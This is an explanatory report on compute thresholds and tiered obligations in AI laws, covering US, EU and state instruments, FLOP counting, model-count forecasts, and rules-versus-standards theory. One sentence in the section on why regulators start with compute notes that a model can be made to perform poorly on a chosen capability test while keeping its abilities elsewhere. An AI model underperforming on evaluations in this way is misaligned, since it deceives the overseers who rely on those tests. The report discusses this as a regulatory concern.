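# Single thresholds and tiered obligations in AI laws and codes of practice

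## What a threshold does in an AI law

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence usually apply only to the developers of the most powerful models. Most drafters identify those developers with a threshold, a line past which a legal duty begins. In the United States and the European Union, the main threshold is the amount of computing power used to train a model. Some US laws add a test of the developer's size, and the EU's AI Act also sorts the uses of AI by risk. A tier is a group of models, firms or uses that carry the same duties.

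President Biden set the first such threshold in an October 2023 executive order, and the EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws, and in July 2026 a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives introduced a bill called the FRONTIER Act.

### Compute, general-purpose models and safety frameworks

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and write it as a power of ten, so going from 10^25 to 10^26 is a tenfold increase. It is a total rather than a speed, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. Lawmakers care about training compute because models trained with more of it tend to make fewer errors and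 do more things. Errors fall fairly smoothly as compute increases, but practical abilities follow it less closely, since some seem to appear suddenly as models grow and cheap improvements after the main training run can add others. Laws and codes of practice also differ on which operations they count.

The EU Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Americans mostly call this a "foundation model" (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). Researchers use "frontier model" for the most capable models of the moment, so the group changes as models improve. The US laws and bills instead give the term a fixed definition, which is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

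A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Many frameworks contain a ladder, a series of levels that each pair a capability or a degree of risk with stronger safeguards. A developer might promise tighter security for a model's files once tests show that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of such a pairing, and reports that 16 companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without mitigation.

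### Three choices that are easy to confuse

Anyone drafting a threshold law has to decide what to measure, how many lines to draw, and what duty to attach to each line. The term "compute threshold" specifies only what is measured, but commentary often conflates the three decisions and uses it for a whole style of regulation.

Possible measures for a threshold include compute, the model's capabilities, the size of the firm and how the model is used. Bommasani and colleagues add the number of users, as a gauge of a model's effect on the world. Koessler and colleagues compare thresholds based on compute, capabilities and risk. Compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk, but a developer can measure and forecast it early. Capabilities are a better proxy, and easier to evaluate than risk. A limit on risk itself would be ideal, and other industries have such limits. In US aviation, for example,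 the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, nobody can yet estimate the corresponding probabilities reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter to identify models for closer scrutiny, and capabilities as the main trigger for extra safeguards.

That ordering is based on closeness to risk, but legislatures have other concerns too, and California's has listed some of them. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, when the department recommends changes to the coverage of SB 53, the state's 2025 law, it must consider whether people can determine coverage early, simply, and in a way that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on all three criteria. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas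 nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it has been tested, and two competent testers may disagree.

On the number of lines, the figures in a legal text are a poor guide. California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to produce, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes. It also had a separate operations count for fine-tuned versions of a covered model, meaning versions that someone has trained further for a narrower purpose. All these numbers served to define one covered group, and so the bill had one tier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version of July 2026, has five numbers and three tiers: one for compute, then two pairs of revenue and spending figures that separate the larger developers from the rest. (Models below a law's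 lowest line owe nothing under it, and do not make up a tier.)

The effect of tiers also depends on whether they are based on the developer or the model. In the FRONTIER Act, the tiers above 10^26 depend entirely on the developer's finances. A small laboratory with an unusually dangerous model would stay on the lowest tier, while a very large developer would owe the heaviest duties even for a frontier model that turned out to be harmless. Developers' own tiers mostly depend on the model instead.

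A developer can learn very little from a threshold alone about how much work a law will require. SB 1047 and SB 53 both set their threshold at 10^26, but they are quite different laws. The Carnegie Endowment describes the later state bills, including SB 53, as a move away from liability and toward transparency, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a choice of disclosure over restrictions on capability. A legislature could use the same threshold to require a report, or to require a licence before training begins.

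### One model under three designs

A hypothetical developer with $300 million in annual revenue has trained two models, one with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the other with 0.95 × 10^26. If the law's only requirement is testing by outside experts, hours of testing can be used to measure the burden the law imposes.

A single threshold requires 1,000 hours for every model above 10^26 operations. A two-tier rule requires 300 hours for a model above 10^26 operations, or 1,500 if its developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. A continuous duty has no threshold and adds 100 hours for each 10^25 operations.

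| Case | Single line | Two tiers | Continuous duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, revenue of $300 million | 0 hours | 0 hours | 950 hours |
| Larger model, revenue of $300 million | 1,000 hours | 300 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Larger model, revenue of $600 million | 1,000 hours | 1,500 hours | 1,200 hours |

The larger model took about 26% more compute than the smaller one. Under the continuous duty, its required testing also rises by 26%. Under the single threshold, required testing jumps from nothing to 1,000 hours, which gives a developer planning a run of 1.02 × 10^26 a reason to stop just short of 10^26. Economists call such a jump a notch. The two-tier design has a smaller notch at 10^26 and adds another at $500 million, where required testing increases fivefold for the same model.

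The continuous duty has practical drawbacks that are not shown in the table, although it looks the fairest. Regulators would have to measure the compute of every model, and a 10% disagreement about the count would change every developer's obligations. With a single threshold, the same disagreement matters only for models close to it. Many duties also cannot be scaled. A developer either publishes a safety framework or does not, so it is unclear what increasing that duty by 26% would mean.

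None of the main instruments has a duty that rises continuously with compute, but some duties are worded to scale with risk. Koessler and colleagues cite Article 56(2)(d) of the EU Act, under which the measures for managing risk from the most capable models must be proportionate to the severity and probability of that risk. New York legislators likewise call for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" in the statement of intent in the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. So a law can apply only above a fixed threshold and still require more of developers above it as the risk grows, though the developer, and later perhaps a court, has to work out how much more.

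### The main instruments

The table gives the position at the end of November 2026.

| Instrument | Measure | Number of tiers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Training compute: 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | One | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (June 2024) | For general-purpose models, training compute of 10^25 operations; for other duties, the use of the system | Two for general-purpose models, besides the levels for uses | In force, with duties phased in |
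| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | One | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, then the developer's revenue | Two | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, later amended) | 10^26 operations, then the developer's size | Two | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Frontier models, on the pattern of California and New York | Probably two | Enacted in mid-2026 |
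| Federal FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | 10^26 operations, then the developer's revenue and AI spending | Three | Not enacted; under revision |

SB 53 has two tiers, but people misread it more often than any other entry, taking it for a law with only a 10^26 threshold. A company that reaches 10^26 becomes a "frontier developer" with a basic set of duties. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in combined annual revenue face additional transparency requirements, as Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map* summarises. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue therefore has a lighter set of duties than one with the same model and $600 million.

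The EU Act has two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Some duties apply to these providers generally, and more stringent ones apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", the large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Training compute above 10^25 operations puts a model in that group. The Act also has a separate system of levels for uses of AI. Koessler and colleagues note that some scholars call the boundaries between those levels risk thresholds, but reject the label because the Act does not define the boundaries by the likelihood and severity of harm.

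An early State Senate version of New York's law, like SB 1047, defined a frontier model by 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the knowledge of an existing frontier model. Legislators then repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that distinguishes frontier developers from large frontier developers and has a separate section on disclosure by the large ones. The Illinois law appears to have two tiers as well, an inference from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which describes it as based on the other two laws, with some additional requirements.

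The purpose of the dollar figure changes as you go down the American rows. SB 1047 and the early New York text applied it to the cost of the model, which is roughly the number of operations multiplied by the price of each. Such a test mostly duplicates the compute test, at least at first. As computing gets cheaper, it stops covering models that still exceed 10^26 operations but no longer cost much. The Carnegie Endowment reports the objection that SB 1047's fixed compute threshold would come to capture routine development, and that a developer with more efficient methods could reach worrying capabilities below it. The cost test would have addressed the first part of this objection but not the second. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply their dollar figures to the firm instead, to determine how extensive a developer's obligations are once compute has brought it under the law.

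The last row may change. The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to committee the same day. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the bill and that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes. The outcome matters for the rows above because the July version would bar states from imposing new duties of the same kind. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. The revision would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though Trahan had not yet released the full text.

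### Few lines, long ladders

Why did legislators draw so few lines? And how do those lines work together with the longer ladders that the developers run themselves?

California's criteria suggest one answer to the first question: a threshold is useful to a legislature if people can tell early what crosses it and outsiders can check, and every additional threshold has to pass the same test. Upkeep is another possible reason. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise policymakers to prepare to replace the metric itself as well as update the number, which takes more work when a law has five numbers than when it has one. A single threshold may also help politically, because a promise to leave everyone else alone is easier to believe when the threshold is high and simple. In a statement in The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill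 to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte recommends his bill as one that "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". These explanations are compatible, but they would not all justify the same law.

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is forming around laws that make developers implement and publish safety frameworks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer above the compute threshold and the lower pair of money tests would have to publish a framework identifying the risk thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Congress would therefore decide which developers need a framework, while each developer would set its own risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department.

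This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend, with compute as the filter and capabilities as the trigger. But they also hold that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. If that is right, a law that sets one compute threshold and borrows its tiers from the companies it regulates leaves the more consequential thresholds to those companies. The usual defence is that developers know their own models best and that no regulator could yet set those thresholds well. That defence depends on the present state of the science and could stop being true.

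## Counting training compute and what the number catches

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from two figures that it chooses in advance. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numerical values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that make up the training text. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is:

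training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations. The remaining arithmetic is usually small by comparison.

### Two worked examples and a second method

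Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, lists the same figure. That is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of 10^26.

A hypothetical dense model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would pass the US threshold too. Many large models, however, use a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only some of the parameters, and only those count. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters per token, its total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25, so a model's advertised size is a poor guide to which laws cover it.

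The second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that real training runs achieve only 20% to 60% of peak speed. At 40%, about 30,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips would need 100 days to pass 10^26 operations.

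The methods can disagree. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports two examples from the European Commission. The first is a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and its total of 7.5 × 10^22 operations matches the formula. The second has 1 billion parameters and a total of 6.5 × 10^23, calculated from 370,000 hours of H100 time. The formula would give that total only if the developer had used more than 100 trillion tokens, several times what Meta used for a model 400 times larger. Perhaps the chips also did work that the formula omits, such as running a larger model to teach the small one.

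Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method exists for counting training compute, but doubt that the details matter much, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor-of-two error amounts to six months of growth. This is more reassuring for a regulator who wants a rough list of the largest models than for a developer whose model sits just under the threshold.

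### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The formula above covers pre-training, the long first run on a broad body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, selected datasets. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Some of the training text may be synthetic, meaning another model generated it.

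Fine-tuning takes the same 6 operations per parameter per token. Generating text takes only about 2, because the parameters aren't adjusted. Reinforcement learning involves both generating text and training on it. If the trillion-parameter model generated 5 trillion tokens of practice answers and was then trained on all of them, this would add roughly 4 × 10^25 operations, a third of its pre-training total.

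A recital to the EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the training compute total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, for three reasons. The research linking compute to performance measured pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1%, and the most they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model. And other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep recounting.

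Their second reason is weaker now because the percentages predate large reinforcement-learning runs. The third still holds for small changes by outside companies, but it hardly justifies ignoring a large run by the original developer. Even a modest addition can push a model over the threshold if it is already close. The smaller model in the earlier example, at 0.95 × 10^26 operations, would pass 10^26 with about 6% more.

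In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose a compromise in which US law would count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose this figure because fine-tuning produces a statistically significant performance gain, of about 2%, when it reaches 14.4%. The proposal would exempt most routine fine-tuning, but it would also create a small incentive to stop just below the threshold, since fine-tuning at 14% would add nothing to the official total.

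### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 was the first instrument to use a count of training operations as a trigger. It set its main threshold at 10^26 operations and a lower one, 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. A separate threshold for computing clusters was based on their capacity per second, so a company could meet it by possessing enough hardware, whatever it used the hardware for.

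Companies had to report to the government any current or planned development of a covered model, how they protected the model's files from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. The order did not directly require red-teaming, but Heim and Koessler argue that a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible. The order also told the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly.

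The drafters meant the general threshold to cover future models. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, though researchers had estimated that one biological model exceeded the lower threshold. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10^26, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. So on public estimates, no company released a model above the general threshold while the order was in force, although the duty to report planned and ongoing work may have applied before release.

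The biological threshold was the more doubtful of the two. Heim and Koessler point out that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so many more laboratories can build them. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and researchers have little evidence on how their abilities grow with compute. A low threshold may cover many harmless biological models while revealing little about the dangerous ones.

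### Why regulators start with compute

Developers plan training runs that use tens of thousands of chips in advance, so a regulator who uses compute thresholds can ask for better security while the model is still in training. Capability tests are also easier to manipulate than compute. Heim and Koessler note that a developer could make a model perform poorly on a chosen test without making it less capable elsewhere. Using less compute with the same methods, by contrast, generally makes the model worse.

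Training compute also correlates with spending. Assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore exempts most start-ups and universities without a separate test of size. This protection weakens over time because the compute that a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years. On that trend, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $35 million in 2026.

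Outsiders can also check the figure if they have the records. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design. Without such records, checks are much weaker. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it.

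Training compute is an even weaker indicator of danger, because it is linked to risk only through error rates and abilities, and each link is imperfect. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an imperfect proxy even for generality and capabilities, but prefer it for now because it combines model size and the amount of data into one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

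Heim and Koessler therefore accept compute as grounds for notification, testing and some precautions that the developer may later drop, but not for permanent and expensive safeguards. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which platforms with 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they pose to society, though the user count is not taken as a measure of harm.

### Cheaper routes to the same capability

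Critics mostly dispute the assumption that a given amount of compute will keep corresponding to the same level of ability. Researchers keep finding methods that need less compute for the same result, and Epoch AI reports estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. If a capability took 10^26 operations in October 2023, three years later it would take about 1.7 × 10^25 at the slow rate and about 7 × 10^23 at the fast one. Both figures are below the US threshold, and the second is also below the EU's.

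The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold each year, but that would catch more small developers just as better methods and cheaper chips are bringing more of them into range. Heim and Koessler describe this as a possible dilemma and do not claim to resolve it. They add that the rate of algorithmic progress is only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, since society may also get better at defending itself. For example, a cyberattack tool that was alarming in 2023 is less alarming once defenders have used similar tools to fix the weaknesses it exploits.

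"Effective compute" adjusts the count for better algorithms by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed for the same performance. Heim and Koessler think it is useful inside companies but advise regulators against it for now. Developers would have to agree on which performance to measure and when, and nobody would know the adjusted count before training. It would therefore lose much of what makes compute attractive as a first filter.

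Pistillo and Villalobos are more concerned with techniques that a developer could adopt deliberately. One group of these, which includes distillation, uses an existing "teacher" model to train a new "student" with less compute. They estimate that this can reduce compute by a factor of up to about ten and suggest that regulators adjust for it, so a student that used 2 × 10^25 operations might count as if it had used 2 × 10^26. They describe a gap that arises when the teacher is also below the threshold, which the early New York bill's clause on distillation would not have closed.

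Another technique is model expansion, in which the developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. The paper estimates that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute. A model that would have needed 10^26 operations from scratch might then need between 2.4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. This wide range is a problem for the paper's proposed correction, because the same model could fall inside or outside the law depending on which percentage the regulator picked. The paper acknowledges that current estimates of these savings come from experiments designed for other purposes.

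The hardest case is inference, the computing a model does each time it answers. A developer can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and selecting the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed about a hundredfold. For mathematics and coding, they find that using 100,000 to a million times more can reduce it 1,000- to 10,000-fold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass, but may take only 10^24 when it can make repeated attempts. The EU Act and Executive Order 14110 don't take inference compute into account.

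Training with less compute and using more at inference saves money once, but the extra inference cost recurs with every answer. A company serving millions of people would struggle to spend a thousand times more on each query. This constraint matters much less for a well-funded attacker who needs only a few very good answers.

Heim and Koessler reply differently on post-training improvements in general. They cite gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, but doubt that these would let a small model overtake one with far more pre-training, since the large model can benefit from them too. The ranking of models by compute would then hold. This is a good answer if the aim is to find the most capable models, but not if it is to catch every model that could help someone make a pathogen, because a model can become that dangerous while larger ones stay ahead of it. Heim and Koessler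 also suggest lowering the threshold by "an order of magnitude or so" to allow for future improvements, but a tenfold margin would not cover a hundredfold saving from inference.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has criticised the use of compute thresholds as a whole. According to Ansari, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that the thresholds do not account for how people use models after training. Heim and Koessler respond that she pays too little attention to the thresholds' purpose, which is to select models for scrutiny, not to measure their risk.

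This reply works much better for false alarms than for misses. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer runs some tests, reports the results and can then drop the unnecessary precautions. That burden is real but limited. If a dangerous model stays below the threshold, its developer has no duty to test it, so the scrutiny never begins.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to update the filter, supplement it with other measures such as the number of users, and keep rules on applications that hold regardless of compute. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. Ansari regards training thresholds as a useful pre-screen but would add duties at the point of use. He finds that 15 of 20 possible mechanisms already have a commercial technical basis, though none of the 20 would be adequate against a highly capable state running the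 model itself.

### How many models pass the line

More models also cross a fixed threshold every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many will do so. They assume that the compute available for AI grows about 4.1 times a year, and that developers use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute between large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table shows their median forecasts from April 2025, with 90% intervals in brackets.

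| Year | Above 10^25, total by year's end | Above 10^26, total by year's end | Within tenfold of the largest model, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two columns are cumulative and the last is not, so comparing 81 with 15 exaggerates the difference. Subtracting each median from the next suggests about 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. Even so, the yearly workload stays roughly level under the relative threshold, while it doubles in two years under the fixed one.

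Epoch AI's May 2025 projection used a different forecasting model and reached a similar near-term figure of around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. The figure is about 10 in its conservative scenario, where investment levels off, and about 80 in its aggressive one, where investors expect widespread automation. By 2030 the conservative, middle and aggressive figures are 61, 235 and 528. The number of covered models would therefore grow about sixfold in three years even in the conservative scenario.

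Both forecasts probably undercount models because they draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which covers the largest models well but smaller ones poorly. Epoch AI also counts all variants built on one training run as a single model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which was derived from V3, count as one. A law that treated each significant variant as a new model would cover more models than the forecasts suggest.

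Counts of existing models are less complete than the forecasts. Epoch AI's public list has 33 models above 10^25, plus 22 that it cannot rule out, but the entries stop in mid-2025. The list is consistent with Kumar and Manning's figure of 45 for the end of 2025, but it can't be used to test their figures for 2026. Only two entries have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI labels speculative. Eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate. Developers have been publishing less about their training, which makes it harder for anyone outside government to count the models a law covers.

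### A line that moves with the largest model

Under a relative threshold, a regulator might identify the existing model with the most training compute at the start of each quarter and cover every new model trained with at least a tenth as much. Kumar and Manning describe a scheme like this. Epoch AI's database uses a simpler relative definition, in which a "frontier model" is one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

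With Grok-3 as the reference, the tenfold line would fall at 4.6 × 10^25. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have estimates, six would qualify. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, would not, although the same model with the same abilities would have been covered had it appeared a year before Grok-3. Kumar and Manning say that whether this is acceptable depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. New and untested abilities are a reason to tie the threshold to the frontier, but known dangers, such as help with biological weapons, remain after someone trains a larger model.

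A moving threshold is also harder to plan around. A developer's duties would depend on the size of a competitor's training run, which the competitor may prefer to keep secret, and the threshold might change before a run planned this year finishes. Fixing the reference model for a set period would help a little. Heim and Koessler add that a regulator would still need the power to correct an automatically adjusted threshold as knowledge of the risks improves.

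Kumar and Manning see two options for governments that keep a fixed threshold as more models cross it. They can take some models out of the law's scope, for instance by raising the threshold. Or they can expand the regulator and lighten the burden on the less risky models above the threshold, which would mean dividing the covered models into tiers.

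## Why lawmakers draw one line: rules, standards and the cost of steps

Dividing covered models into tiers makes a law more detailed, and detail costs money to write and to apply. Long before anyone regulated AI, lawyers and economists had a theory of how those costs affect the choice between rules and standards. A rule is a legal command whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves the content open until someone applies it. A threshold of 10^26 operations is a rule. A law covering any model "capable of causing a catastrophe" would be a standard, because developers could not be sure which models it covered until a regulator or court decided.

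### What rules and standards cost

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) treats the precision of a law as a question of cost. A precise law takes more work to write and fits some cases badly, but it leaves less to argue about later. On this view, lawmakers should choose the degree of precision with the lowest total cost.

The philosopher Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains that a rule rests on a generalisation and still applies in cases where the generalisation is false. A restaurant that bans dogs to keep the room quiet will turn away silent dogs, which lawyers call overinclusion, and admit shouting customers, which they call underinclusion. Similarly, a compute threshold covers some harmless large models and misses some dangerous small ones. Kathleen Sullivan's *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992), on the US Supreme Court, focuses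 more on discretion. A rule binds whoever applies it later, while a standard lets that person go back to the law's purpose.

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule usually costs more to write than a standard, because someone has to work out its content beforehand, but that a standard costs more after that. People must predict how a court will interpret the standard, and they may pay lawyers to help. The court then has to work out in each case what a rule would have settled once.

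It follows that rules pay when the same kind of case comes up often. If a rule costs R more to write than a standard, and saves s each time someone has to interpret or apply the law, it is cheaper overall after n uses when:

n × s > R

Millions of people drive on highways, so it makes sense to study safe speeds once and post a number. For a situation that comes up once a decade, a legislature would do better to require "reasonable" conduct and let a court work out the details if a dispute arises.

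Kaplow's second point is that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. A standard gives them less guidance if a court defines it only after they have acted.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) explains that how finely a law distinguishes between cases is separate from whether it sets those distinctions before or after people act. Both rules and standards can be crude or elaborate. A law with seven compute brackets would be as much a rule as a law with one. A good argument for using a number is therefore not yet an argument for using only one number, although the two are easy to confuse.

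### A field with few cases

Few models are trained with more than 10^26 operations, with about 17 new ones in 2026 on Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. Suppose that writing a detailed rule on how to test these models costs $5 million more than requiring "adequate" testing, and that the rule saves $100,000 in legal and expert work per model. The rule would recover its extra cost after 50 models, and on those forecasts the 50th would arrive in 2028. Testing methods would probably have changed by then, and rewriting the rule would cost more money. Based only on the number of models covered, standards seem to suit frontier developers' duties better than detailed rules.

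The question of who is covered is somewhat different. Every developer that might be covered has to ask it, including those that turn out to be exempt, so n is larger. R is smaller because "10^26 operations" is easy to write. But the developers with a real doubt still number in the dozens or perhaps hundreds, far fewer than the drivers on a highway, so the case for a numerical threshold needs other support.

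A small field also favours rules in one way. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator who doesn't know what compliance costs each firm. Under a standard, the regulator watches what firms do, infers their costs, and then sets the requirement. Firms that are large relative to the market therefore choose their actions partly to influence the result. If a regulator planned to define adequate testing by what four or five leading developers do, each would have a reason to test less or to make testing look expensive. In an industry of thousands, no single firm could move the standard this way. Rules avoid the problem because the requirement is set before firms act.

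In their model, standards do better when compliance costs are very uncertain, as they are for frontier AI, and worse when a firm that has guessed wrong finds it expensive to adjust. An AI developer can cheaply run more tests after release, but it can't get stolen model files back if it learns too late that its security was inadequate. This suggests that security during training is a better subject for an advance rule than testing is. However, the model gives only the direction of these effects, not their size.

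### Three defences of a number

#### Predictability

The usual defence of a numerical threshold is that developers can tell in advance whether the law will apply to them, and Kaplow's point about behaviour supports this. But other legal scholars think lawyers overrate certainty. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, separates uncertainty about the law, about the facts, and about how the law applies to the facts. The last two are everywhere in daily life, so removing the first achieves less than people expect. A developer that knows the threshold is 10^26 still doesn't know what its next model will be able to do, and may not know how much of its synthetic data counts toward the total.

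Baker and Raskolnikov find in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that the effect of legal uncertainty depends on what is uncertain. Risk-neutral firms, which care only about average outcomes, are indifferent to more uncertainty about the chance of detection or the size of the penalty. They can benefit from a less certain law if they act only after a cautious regulator has given approval. That arrangement would resemble a licence. A clear threshold is more useful under a disclosure law, where a developer has to judge for itself whether it is covered.

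So predictability is a real but limited advantage. A company can tell from the threshold that it has duties, but if those duties are vague, it still can't work out what complying will cost. Predictability also isn't a reason to prefer one threshold to three, because a developer can plan around several published thresholds as easily as one if it knows in advance where it will stand on each. A developer usually knows how much compute it will use, but it may be less sure of next year's revenue.

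#### Sparing small firms

A standard can also require less of small firms, for instance by asking only for what is reasonable given their resources, but a small firm would have to pay someone to tell it what the standard requires. If 200 companies each spent $50,000 on legal advice about whether their models were "capable of causing a catastrophe", they would spend $10 million in total, and most would learn that they had no obligations. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, most of them could use the formula for training compute to confirm in a few minutes that they were below it.

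This is probably the best of the three defences, but it weakens as cheaper computing gradually brings small firms over the threshold. A legislature can test firm size directly, although firms in other fields have limited their size to stay below such thresholds. A size test still requires a number, and this time the argument does support having a second number.

#### Regulators who lack expertise

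A regulator with few specialists can check a compute total against a cloud company's records, but would struggle to judge whether a test of a model's ability to help with biological weapons was any good. A compute threshold therefore looks like the sensible choice for an inexperienced agency.

But ignorance also makes rules harder to write. Lawmakers have to decide what a rule says in advance, when they know least, while a standard lets a later decision-maker use what people have learned since. Heim and Koessler concede that the risk at each level of compute is highly uncertain, so a threshold may cover too many models or too few.

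A lack of expertise is a good reason to use a compute threshold only as a first filter. It is also a reason not to add more thresholds. A legislature that wanted a second one at 10^27 operations would need some idea of what changes between 10^26 and 10^27, and it can't get that from the research on training compute.

### A number for who, a standard for what

The main AI laws already combine rules and standards. The EU's threshold of 10^25, which political bargaining also shaped, is a rule that determines who owes the stricter duties, while the duty to manage risk proportionately is a standard. California's SB 53 also uses a rule to determine which developers it covers, but it leaves the larger ones to write their own safety frameworks. A framework is an unusual hybrid because it fixes content in advance, as a rule does, but the developer writes it, and some laws then require the developer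 to follow it.

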